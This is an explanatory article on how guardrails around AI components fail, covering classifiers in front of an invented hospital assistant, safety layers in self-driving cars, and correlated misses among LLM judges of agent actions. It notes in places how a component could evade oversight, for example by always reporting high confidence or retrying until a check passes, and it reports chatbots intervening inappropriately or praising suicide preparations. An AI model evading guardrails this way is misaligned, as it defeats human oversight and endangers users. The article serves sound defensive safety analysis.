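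The theorem has limited bearing on ordinary products. Real models' answers have a maximum length, so the number of possible outputs is finite, and Amer and colleagues acknowledge that an exact guardrail then exists in principle. The theorem also doesn't set a minimum error rate in everyday use. Suppose someone sorted a finite set of outputs, making up 99.9% of what a model produces, into permitted and prohibited. A guardrail that passed the permitted outputs in that set and blocked everything else would never pass a prohibited output, and it would wrongly block less than 0.1% of outputs.

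The theorem is more useful as advice about where to put a guardrail. A gate that monitors the hospital's script as it runs can block the deletion of a record when the script attempts it. Amer and colleagues show that such a gate can be exact if someone has listed the harmful actions and the gate can detect and stop every action. This works for deleting records or sending payments, but not for a misleading answer to a patient, where the harmful action is delivering the text itself.

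The other limit, a more immediate problem for the hospital, is that a guardrail can only check the information it receives. Suppose two patients each ask whether they can take ibuprofen for back pain. One takes no other medicines, while the other takes a blood thinner, which makes ibuprofen dangerous, but does not mention it. If the guardrail receives only their messages, it cannot tell which patient would be endangered by the answer "yes".

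Wan and colleagues prove that any guardrail in this position must satisfy

$$\bar{\alpha} + \beta + \delta \geq 1$$

Here $\bar{\alpha}$ is the highest acceptable chance of letting the answer through to the patient for whom it is dangerous, and $\beta$ is the highest acceptable chance of withholding it from the patient for whom it is safe. The third term, $\delta$, measures how different the two cases look to the guardrail, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if the guardrail can always tell them apart.

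The guardrail lets the answer through to the patient in danger with probability at most $\bar{\alpha}$. Because the two cases differ by only $\delta$ in what the guardrail observes, it lets the answer through to the other patient with probability at most $\bar{\alpha} + \delta$. To be useful, the guardrail must let the answer through to that other patient with probability at least $1 - \beta$, which gives the inequality.

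If the guardrail sees only the two messages and they are worded identically, $\delta$ is 0. A hospital that tolerates misses in 5% of unsafe cases must then withhold the answer from at least 95% of the patients for whom it is safe. If small differences in wording raise $\delta$ to 0.3, this minimum falls to 65%. Further training cannot remove the limit, because the messages do not contain enough information to tell the two kinds of case apart reliably.

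Wan and colleagues stress that a product can still be safe under these conditions. The hospital could offer the assistant only to patients who take no blood thinners. It could restrict the assistant to answers that are safe for both patients, such as advice to ask a pharmacist first, or send every such question to the nurse. It could also raise $\delta$ by giving the guardrail access to medication records or by having it ask what else the patient takes, though asking doesn't help if the patient again forgets to mention the blood thinner.

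### Leaving no way round

Even a guardrail that recognises every danger protects only the channels it covers. Wan and colleagues explicitly require that the AI component have no channel to the outside world except through the guardrail. If the component can bypass the guardrail with some probability, the chance of an unsafe action is at least that probability multiplied by the component's own rate of unsafe actions, which tests of the guardrail do not measure.

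Suppose the hospital adds a telephone line to its assistant and nobody connects the line to the classifier. The classifier misses 6% of dangerous questions, as before, but 5% of all dangerous questions now arrive by telephone and go straight to the model. The share that gets past is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.06 = 10.7\%$$

The product's miss rate has nearly doubled, although the classifier works exactly as well as it did.

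Some bypasses look like sensible features. For example, a developer might save time by skipping the check when the AI component reports high confidence. Wan and colleagues point out that an AI component that always reports high confidence would then never be checked. The AI component can safely narrow the guardrail's list of safe actions, however, because the guardrail has already approved everything that remains on it.

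Faults can also reach the guardrail through its inputs. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a self-driving car with a safety layer that detects obstacles without AI, using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The safety layer brakes if the car's AI obstacle detector has missed an obstacle. On its own it is overcautious, because it treats an obstacle in the next lane as being in the car's path. The researchers wanted it to use the AI component's lane detection, and asked which AI outputs it could use without losing its safety guarantee.

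One analysis concludes that the safety layer may use outputs unconnected with the AI obstacle detector, such as lane detection, but not outputs on which that detector depends. Suppose the AI obstacle detector and the safety layer's own obstacle detector both used images from the same AI preprocessing stage. Let $f_1$ be the chance that a fault in the AI obstacle detector spoils the car's plan, and $f_3$ the chance that a fault in the shared stage also affects the safety layer. When both the shared stage and the AI obstacle detector are faulty, the plan fails with probability $f_1 f_3$. With separate inputs, that probability would be zero. This is a common-cause failure, and avoiding it requires knowing how the AI component works inside.

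If lane detection and the AI obstacle detector both fail, the new design is riskier than the old one, because the safety layer may ignore an obstacle that it would previously have braked for. Bansal and colleagues argue that the old guarantee never covered faults in lane detection, since a car that cannot find its lane is in danger anyway. They are right about the guarantee, but passengers still face the extra risk.

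Engineers can close many of these routes. Sha's approach requires the simple component to work correctly, respond in time and be protected from the complex component. He suggests putting the simple controller on a dedicated chip, where faults in the operating system cannot affect it. The hospital could similarly give the language model no network access except through the guardrail. But someone has to check this again whenever the AI component gains a tool or the product gains a channel. Products with several guardrails need more care, because Wan and colleagues prove their result for a single gate and say the calculation would have to be redone for several gates on separate channels.

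### Reaching a safe fallback in time

A guardrail may detect a danger when it can no longer prevent the harm. If a car at motorway speed detects a wall two metres ahead, no fallback, such as braking, will work in time. Wan and colleagues therefore count an action as acceptable only if it is safe now and leaves the fallback available afterwards. This means the guardrail has to reject some actions that are harmless in themselves, such as speeding up in fog.

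The safety layer that Bansal and colleagues describe shows what such a guarantee involves. Its lidar detector is certain to find an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ whenever

$$y \geq kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the detection program. An obstacle of height $y$ is therefore certain to come into view by the time it is $(y-b)/k$ away. The car must be able to stop within that distance, and this sets a maximum speed. A lower obstacle comes into view later, so the car has to drive more slowly to be safe from it.

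The guarantee holds only below that speed. It also assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles do not move. The researchers note that it still applies if an obstacle is moving away from the car, which covers much motorway driving, but it does not cover a child running into the road. An analyst can accept each of these assumptions, but the AI component controls how fast the car drives and where. How often the guarantee applies therefore depends on the AI component, which the separation argument leaves out.

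A text filter also has to act in time, because many chatbots stream their answers, showing each word as the model produces it. The filter cannot withdraw a sentence that the patient has already read. According to *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a guardrail that waits for the whole answer may act after the user has seen the harmful part. One that checks every token (a word or part of a word) acts sooner, but its verdicts are unstable because it judges fragments.

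SentGuard works between these extremes. It holds back each sentence until it has checked the answer so far. The model writes the next sentence during the check, so the user notices little delay after the first sentence. In tests on five benchmarks, SentGuard detected 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point.

In the hospital's case, showing even two sentences before the guardrail blocks an answer could cause harm. Suppose the model begins, "Yes, you can take your evening tablet." The second sentence makes an exception for anyone who took a double dose that morning, and the guardrail blocks the answer at the third. By then, a patient may have stopped reading after the first sentence and taken the tablet. The hospital can avoid this by not streaming answers. Patients with medication questions can wait a few seconds while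 a filter checks the complete answer, so the hospital would need a good reason to stream.

The fallback itself must also be safe. Patients recovering from surgery can often press a button for more morphine. Sha uses the morphine pump as an example of a safe system with an unverifiable component, the patient. The pump can ignore further presses once the patient has had enough. Withholding an answer about medicines is less clearly safe, and some real fallbacks have done harm.

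### Whether the error rate holds in use

A guardrail's error rate can change when its inputs change, as the tests of Llama Guard on different benchmarks showed. Wan and colleagues identify another cause, which applies even if the measured rate is accurate. Many AI products generate several proposals and use the first one the guardrail accepts, and an agent whose action is rejected will often try another.

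Suppose a guardrail wrongly accepts an unsafe proposal with probability $\alpha$, and the AI component makes $k$ proposals, all unsafe. If the guardrail's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^k$$

With an error rate of 5%, the chance of at least one error is 40% after 10 proposals and 92% after 50. This can happen without anyone attacking the product. The same effect helps a patient who rewords a blocked question, but software can make 50 attempts in the time a person needs for one.

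The result depends heavily on the assumption that the guardrail's errors are independent. If the guardrail errs either on every proposal or on none, retries make no difference. In the worst case, its errors never overlap, so each new proposal adds 5 percentage points to the chance of at least one error.

| Unsafe proposals | Errors always coincide | Errors independent | Errors never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
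| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

A developer cannot tell which column applies by measuring the guardrail's error rate on single proposals. The right column depends on how varied the AI component's proposals are, and a new version may produce more varied proposals than the last.

One remedy is to limit the number of attempts. If the product allows at most 10 and the developer wants an overall error rate of no more than 5%, an error rate of 0.5% per proposal is low enough in every column. But a stricter guardrail usually raises more false alarms. The limit also has to apply to the whole task, including restarts, because otherwise an agent that starts the task again gets 10 more attempts.

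Wan and colleagues propose a more thorough repair. The guardrail first works out the full set of actions it will accept in the current situation, instead of judging proposals one at a time. The developer then has to show that there is only a small probability that the set contains any unsafe action. The AI component may choose any action in the set, and choosing one outside it triggers the fallback.

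The number of attempts no longer matters, because no choice from a set of only safe actions can be unsafe. But if the set contains even one unsafe action, a sufficiently bad or hostile AI component will find it. The highest possible risk of executing an unsafe proposal, over all AI components, is therefore exactly the probability that the set contains an unsafe action. Wan and colleagues prove that a guarantee covering every possible AI component requires such control over the whole set.

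A guardrail often does not know the exact situation, so they have it consider every situation that its observations have not ruled out. If $C$ is the collection of those situations and $A(x)$ is the set of actions that are acceptable in situation $x$, the guardrail accepts only

$$\bigcap_{x \in C} A(x)$$

which are the actions acceptable in all of them. Over the whole period of use, the probability of a safety violation is then at most

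$$\Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

The first term, $\Gamma$, is the chance that the true situation ever falls outside $C$. Each $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance that the guardrail miscalculates the set at step $t$, which is zero if it uses a fixed, correct procedure instead of random sampling. The last term, $\eta$, is the risk that remains in the design, including the fallback. If $\Gamma$ and $\eta$ were 0.1% each and every $\varepsilon_t$ were zero, the total risk would be at most 0.2% with any AI component, even if someone replaced it halfway through.

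This form of the separation argument works, but it requires a very reliable estimate of the situation. Suppose a guardrail relies on 13 sensor readings, each with a range that contains the true value 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 13 ranges are right at once only 51% of the time. The estimate must also remain reliable whatever the AI component does. Wan and colleagues warn that a guardrail calibrated on one AI component's behaviour will not necessarily keep its error rate with another. Developers usually test a content classifier in this way, on messages and answers from their existing product.

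A robot arm's safe actions can be specified, for example as all speeds below a limit, but it is impossible to write down every safe answer to patients' questions. The hospital could approximate such a list by restricting its assistant to sentences that pharmacists have approved for patients taking particular medicines. The language model would then only choose among those sentences, and the hospital could replace the model without worrying that a new version might invent a dose. However, the assistant could not answer questions the pharmacists had not foreseen, and answering such questions is much of the reason for using a language model.

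Developers can go further and prove a guardrail's logic correct. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) does this for a monitor that watches a robot working beside a person. The monitor uses readings such as distance, speed and force to assign one of four risk levels, then picks one of four actions, ranging from carrying on to an emergency stop. Rashid wrote it in Lean, a language in which the same definitions can run as a program and be used in machine-checked proofs. The proofs show that the monitor never lets the robot carry on as normal when the assessed risk is above the lowest level, and that it always picks the mildest action its policy permits.

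This removes one source of error, a mismatch between the program and the design. But the proofs start from the readings and don't cover how the monitor gets them from the sensors. They also take the thresholds as given, and Rashid leaves each user to confirm that these suit the application. If the stopping distance is set to half a metre and the robot needs a full metre, the monitor can follow its specification and the robot can still hit someone.

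### What still needs analysis in the AI component

The safety argument for a geofenced drone can rest largely on the guardrail alone. If the position fix is reliable and the override always works, developers can leave the AI component out of the analysis of one hazard, flight outside the permitted airspace. A content classifier in front of a language model can't support the safety argument alone, because it misses some dangers and how often it does so depends on the model's behaviour. Most products fall between these two cases, and their developers need to know several things about the AI component.

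How often a guardrail fails depends partly on how often the AI component makes demands on it. Suppose a guardrail misses one demand in 1,000. If the AI component makes 10 demands a year, the developers can expect one miss in a century. If it makes 10 a day, they can expect between three and four misses a year.

How often the guardrail has to act matters even if it never misses, because fallbacks have drawbacks. Nuclear power stations have an emergency shutdown system that operators trust to work, but they also have a separate system that acts earlier to keep the plant within safe limits, partly because a shutdown is disruptive and expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a similar arrangement for self-driving cars. In one example, the main AI system classifies an object in the road as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. An emergency guardrail that cannot identify the object would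 brake hard at close range. A second AI system, focused on safety, could have changed lanes well before that. Developers need evidence that this second system makes emergency braking rare enough to be tolerable, but they don't need to prove it reliable for this purpose.

Developers also need to know what kinds of error the AI component makes, because every guardrail covers only some of them. The geofence does not stop a drone from hitting a crane inside its permitted airspace. The lidar safety layer detects that an obstacle exists but not what it is. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of reports from San Francisco of robotaxis obstructing emergency crews, an error that a collision guardrail would miss because nothing collides. The hospital's dose filter would pass an answer giving a normal dose of the wrong medicine. To find such gaps, someone has to list the ways the AI component can go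 wrong and compare the list with what the guardrail can detect.

Each update can change the answers. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company may replace the AI component without a new safety argument if it has met all their conditions and does not change the estimate of the situation, the calculation of acceptable actions or the fallback. A company that has not met all the conditions should check what the update changes. Suppose the hospital installs a new language model that writes several drafts and submits them to an output filter until one passes. The new model is more accurate than the old one, and the filter and its test results are the same. But the old model submitted only one draft per question, so the filter's measured miss rate no longer describes how often a dangerous answer reaches a patient.

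## Whether the guardrail and the AI component fail together

If the AI component and the guardrail each fail on one dangerous question in 10,000, it is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that both fail on only one question in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same figures and call the calculation simplistic. The rate at which both fail is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

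where $A$ is a failure of the AI component, $B$ is a miss by the guardrail, and $P(B \mid A)$ is the share of the AI component's failures that the guardrail also misses. Multiplying the two ordinary rates puts $P(B)$ in place of $P(B \mid A)$. That is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that the guardrail is no more likely to miss a question because the AI component gets it wrong. If the guardrail misses half of the questions that the AI component gets wrong, both fail on one question in 20,000, which is 5,000 times the predicted rate.

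Much weaker dependence also matters when failures are rare. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rate for two parts with failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1 \sigma_2$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if they are independent, and each $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$ is the standard deviation of one part's failures. If each part fails 1 time in 10,000, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the joint failure rate to about 1 in a million, which is about 100 times the rate for independent failures.

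Adding more parts doesn't solve the problem. In a lecture on reliability, Zio (2025) considers parts that each fail with probability 0.2. If 15 of them run in parallel and fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is about 3 in 100 billion. But if they share a power supply that fails with probability 1 in 100,000, the probability that all of them fail is at least 1 in 100,000, which is roughly 300,000 times higher.

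### Common causes and the beta factor

A shared power supply is a source of common-cause failure. In the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, the term means that one or more events make separate channels fail at the same time, causing the system to fail. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the root cause, which makes a part fail, from the coupling factor, which exposes several parts to that cause. Sand in a pipe may be the root cause of a valve failure, and having two similar valves on the same pipe is a coupling factor. Engineers can filter out the sand or move one of the valves.

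One report describes a fire during which several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly. The same hydraulic unit powered all of them, and a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines. Inspecting each valve separately might not have revealed the problem.

The beta factor, $\beta$, is the share of a part's failures that come from a common cause. If two similar parts each fail with probability $p$, both fail with a probability of roughly

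$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and $\beta$ is 10%, the first term is 1 in 100,000 and the second is less than 1 in 100 million, so nearly all joint failures come from the common cause.

Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They proposed beta factors of 11% to 20% for the main types of safety equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's data handbook. Engineers who relied on the handbook had therefore been underestimating common-cause failures by a factor of two to four.

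The beta factor works best for groups of similar parts, such as valves of one type. A language model and the classifier in front of it have different failure rates and fail in different ways, so a single $\beta$ describes them poorly.

### Whether separate development helps

One defence against common causes is design diversity, which means using different methods to do the same job. For example, engineers can measure the level of liquid in a tank using two different physical principles. The software equivalent is N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and the product uses the output that most of the programs give.

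Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written in this way fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

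Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Based on the paper's statistics, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some students, including students at different universities, made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these shared mistakes.

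Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program, and said that N-version programming could still improve reliability, though perhaps by less than the theory predicts. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

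In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. Models from several companies produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models.

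Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

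A guardrail can stop a dangerous answer on its own, whereas a vote needs a majority. But it has the same weakness as a vote, because it adds no protection on inputs where it and the AI component both fail.

### What the parts of an AI product may share

Someone looking for common causes can start from what the parts have in common. In the invented hospital assistant, the list might look like this:

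| Shared cause | Example in the invented hospital assistant |
|---|---|
| Base model | The classifier and the language model are versions of the same model, and both misread a slang name for a drug. |
| Training data | Both learned from web pages that leave out a drug interaction. |
| Sensors or records | Both use a medication record that omits the patient's blood thinner. |
| Supplier | One company builds both, tests them on the same questions and overlooks the same gap. |
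| Policy text | The hospital's policy omits herbal remedies, so neither part treats them as a risk. |
| Cloud service | An outage disables the classifier and the nurse's message queue together. |
| Inputs that are hard for everyone | A patient describes a double dose so vaguely that even a pharmacist might misunderstand. |

Replacing one of the shared parts removes some of these causes. For self-driving cars, where a guardrail may depend on the same AI perception as the planner, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the guardrail its own sensors or its own perception software. That software could be simpler than the car's main system, because it could put a safety margin around every object without identifying it. However, two systems that perceive the road differently will sometimes disagree, and managing those disagreements without false alarms is difficult.

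Buying the guardrail from another company may help less than expected. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers make correlated errors. It also notes that language models used as checkers do particularly badly on wrong answers with elaborate explanations. In one setting, such answers raised the rate of confident errors from 1.5% to 7.9%. This matters to the hospital because its language model may explain a wrong dose as fluently as a right one.

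### A test of rules and judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different guardrails for AI agents miss the same dangerous action. The study used 1,119 proposed actions, such as commands that might delete a database or expose a password. Of these, 560 were labelled as actions to block, 379 as actions to allow and 180 as actions to allow with a warning. Yang calculated miss rates from the 560 actions labelled to block.

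One guardrail was a rule layer that compares the text of an action with 174 fixed patterns. The other four were judges, which are general-purpose language models that read an action and return a verdict. Three of the judges were Anthropic models from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines, and the fourth was OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Pair | Miss rate of each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
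|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Multiplying the individual miss rates nearly predicted how often the rule layer and Opus both missed a dangerous action, but it underestimated the joint misses of the two judges, Opus and Haiku, by a factor of almost five. Opus missed 59 dangerous actions. The rule layer missed 7 of those (12%), which is about its usual rate. Haiku missed 29 of them (49%), compared with 10.5% of dangerous actions overall.

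The study tested guardrails on actions that people wrote or generated, so it compares the guardrails with each other and not with the agent they guard. It is still relevant to guardrails built from language models, because the AI components they check are often language models too.

Yang summarises each combination as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers, all with the same typical miss rate, that would miss as much as the real combination does:

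$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

$P_{\text{joint}}$ is the share of dangerous actions that every layer misses, and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For two layers, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their rates. Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5%, so $g$ is 0.105, and

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.052}{\ln 0.105} = \frac{-2.96}{-2.25} \approx 1.3$$

If two independent layers each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time. Haiku and Opus both missed 5.2% of dangerous actions, which makes the pair equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers. The rule layer and Opus together are equivalent to about 2.1.

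The share of cases that both layers miss cannot exceed the share that the better layer misses, so $n$ is at least $\ln p_{\min} / \ln g$, where $p_{\min}$ is the lower miss rate. This minimum is 1 if the two miss rates are equal and rises as they diverge. If one layer misses 10% and the other 86%, $n$ is at least 1.9, even if the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one misses. A value close to 2 is therefore evidence that the layers fail independently only if the minimum is well below 2.

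The pattern held for the other pairs. A guardrail in the study could refer an action to a human instead of deciding, and the figures above count these referrals as catches. When Yang counted them as misses, any two of the four judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, all four together were worth 1.65, and the rule layer with any one judge was worth 1.9 to 2.1. Adding a judge from another company made little difference, since pairs that included a DeepSeek model were worth about 1.3 layers.

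### What an extra layer adds

A new guardrail helps only with dangers that the existing ones miss, and its accuracy alone does not show how many of those it will catch. For each of the four possible sets of three judges, Yang counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but a new layer caught, then added up the four counts. With referrals counted as misses, the total was 86 for the rule layer and 22 for a fourth judge, although their miss rates on their own were almost the same (13.9% and 13.3%).

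Yang then added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The count stayed at 86, because no set of three judges had missed any of the newly caught actions. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, still caught 9 that the judges had missed. A company that considered only each guardrail's own accuracy might have added the cloud rules and rejected the list.

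Even if a guardrail fails independently of the AI component, it may still miss many of the same dangerous actions. The rule layer missed 52.9% of 87 dangerous actions from a collection that the default rules did not target. If its misses are independent of a judge's, it still lets through about half of what the judge misses.

Changing how referrals to a human were counted also reversed five of the study's conclusions. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses. Which count is right depends on whether someone is available to respond to the referrals.

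No attacker adapted to the guardrails during the study. Someone who knows the 174 patterns can write a command that matches none of them, and might also word it to mislead the judges. Yang's project supplied the rules and all three collections of actions. On the main collections, Yang found no detectable overlap between the rule layer and the judges but could not establish that they were independent. On 558 risky commands from another team, every guardrail missed most cases, and the rule layer and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

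### Shared difficulty or shared design

Two guardrails can miss the same inputs because they share a design or because those inputs are hard for any guardrail. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make separately built programs fail together.

Suppose two guardrails have nothing in common. Each misses 1% of easy dangerous questions and 50% of hard ones, and 10% of dangerous questions are hard. Each guardrail's overall miss rate is

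$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 5.9\%$$

Multiplying the two overall rates predicts that both miss 0.35% of dangerous questions. But the true figure is

$$0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.5^2 = 2.5\%$$

which is seven times higher, even though the guardrails fail independently within each group of questions.

If two guardrails miss the same questions because they share a base model, replacing one of them should help. If they do so because the questions are hard, a guardrail of a different design may miss them too, and the hospital might do better to ask patients for more information or send such questions to a nurse.

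Nobody has yet reliably separated the two explanations. Yang rated the difficulty of each action by how many other guardrails missed it. Difficulty accounted for 31.8% to 61.8% of the excess overlap between judges, depending on which guardrails supplied the rating and how Yang counted referrals. Including the rule layer in the rating lowered the share, because the actions that layer misses are not especially hard for language models.

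Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards for language models against deliberate attacks. For pairs of safeguards that did not include a separate guard classifier, difficulty explained 71% of the overlap in failures. That share fell by about half on a second language model, which was more resistant to the attacks. They could not attribute the remaining overlap to shared design, because all the safeguards were also tested with the same attack method and the same model graded the answers.

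### What a developer can claim without independence

Even with no information about overlap, the miss rates of two guardrails set limits on how often both miss:

$$\max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 - 1) \;\leq\; P(\text{both miss}) \;\leq\; \min(p_1, p_2)$$

The upper limit holds because the two can't both miss a question more often than the better one misses. The hospital's classifier misses 6% of dangerous questions. If an output filter would miss 10% of the same questions, both would miss between 0% and 6% of them. If their misses were independent, the figure would be 0.6%, but the hospital can't claim that from the two separate rates.

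The limits are much more useful when every layer has to work. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three layers for AI agents such as care robots. One checks the plan against the user's intent and the rules, another checks that the surroundings are suitable, and a third controls the robot's movements. Each layer deals with a different danger, so the robot is safe only if all three do their jobs. The chance of that is at least

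$$1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)$$

where each $q$ is the chance that one layer fails. If each fails 1% of the time, the robot is safe at least 97% of the time, and assuming independence would raise that only to 97.03%. But if the three layers were backups for the same danger, independence would predict that all three fail one time in a million, while the guaranteed limit would be one time in a hundred. Independence therefore matters most when a developer relies on one guardrail to catch what another misses.

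A developer can narrow the limits by measuring how often both components miss the same question. Suppose the hospital collects 500 dangerous questions that its classifier missed and finds that the output filter misses 60 of them, or 12%. The estimated rate at which both miss is then $0.06 \times 0.12 = 0.72\%$, without assuming that they fail independently. The hard part is collecting the 500 misses, which takes more than 8,000 dangerous questions at a 6% miss rate.

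Testing cannot realistically show that a product's failure rate is extremely low. If a product passes $n$ independent, representative tests without a failure, its developers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$, so they would need about 300 million tests without a failure to support a rate of 1 in 100 million. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that, for software on which lives depend, experiments cannot justify the assumption that components fail independently at such low failure rates, and that expert opinion is not strong enough to replace experiments.

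Simple guardrails offer another way to make a strong claim. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss guardrails so thoroughly assured that engineers can treat them as "possibly perfect". Let $q$ be the probability that such a guardrail contains any fault that could make it miss, and $p$ the rate at which the AI component fails. If the guardrail has no fault, the two never fail together. If it has one, the worst case is that it misses every failure of the AI component. The probability that both fail is therefore at most

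$$p \times q$$

provided that the estimate of $p$ holds whether or not the guardrail has a fault. If the AI component fails once in 10,000 times and engineers are 99% sure that the guardrail is free of faults, the limit is one in a million.

The hospital might be able to make this argument for its dose filter, as long as it counts an error in the table of maximum doses as a fault. It cannot make the argument for the classifier, which is already known to miss 6% of dangerous questions. For the classifier, $q$ is therefore 1, and the limit is no lower than the language model's own failure rate.

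## Harm that the guardrail itself can cause

A guardrail can hurt people even if it catches most dangers and fails independently of the AI component. The break-even calculation for the hospital's classifier represented this harm with one number, $b$, the chance that a false alarm harms a patient. In real products, guardrails cause harm in several ways, some of which don't involve a false alarm.

### Withholding something that people need

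Amer and colleagues, who proved that some policies have no exact guardrail, also argue that withholding information can itself endanger people. A policy lists what a guardrail must block, but nobody can list everything that someone will need, so a filter may follow its policy perfectly and still hold back a warning or a remedy. Their hypothetical examples are a research tool that withholds the hypothesis that would have led to a remedy, and a security tool that rejects the unfamiliar approach that would have exposed a weakness. They don't claim that any real filter has done this.

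Suppose the invented hospital forbids its assistant from discussing overdoses. The filter then blocks an answer explaining that someone who has taken too much paracetamol can feel well for a day while the drug damages the liver. A patient who feels fine may not go to hospital without knowing this.

The hospital might want to promise that its filter will never withhold an answer if doing so could hurt someone. Since the hospital can't know in advance which answers those are, the filter would have to be exact, which is impossible for some policies. Amer and colleagues accept that a weaker promise may be possible, because several answers can meet the same need. For example, the filter could replace any blocked answer about overdoses with one approved message that explains the delayed symptoms and gives an emergency number.

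Blocked answers also leave few traces. A filter might block the warning that would have revealed its flaw, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the filter is harmless. The hospital's pharmacists would have to read a sample of blocked answers to find out whether it does harm.

The evidence is more concrete for chatbots whose users mention suicide. Many of these chatbots respond by recommending a crisis line, and they can err by missing a crisis or by intervening when they should not.

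ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, can show a banner that links to the US crisis line 988. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the product with 14 written cases of patients who had suicidal thoughts, each in 16 variants. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 cases. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did, the reverse of what clinical risk would suggest. In a separate case, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the patient described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also contained normal test results.

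The models themselves seem to have become better at detection, at least of direct statements. *InvisibleBench* (2025) found that four models detected on average 37% of direct statements and 14% of indirect signals, although the results were provisional and another language model did the scoring. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). In every conversation the chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply. But *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a companion chatbot that praised a simulated widow's preparations for suicide and gave her no crisis resource in 20 turns.

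A mistaken intervention can do new damage, whereas a miss usually leaves the user no worse off than if the product had no guardrail. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) examined how language models handle prolonged exposure, a therapy in which patients revisit a traumatic memory and learn that they can survive the distress. In 274 flagged cases, the models brought up crisis lines or emergency services during exercises where this was clinically inappropriate. Gemini accounted for 139 of these cases and Claude Sonnet for 2.

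These models learned this behavior in training, so the fault lay in the AI component. But an external filter triggered by the same distressing words would interrupt the same exercises, even if the model itself had learned not to.

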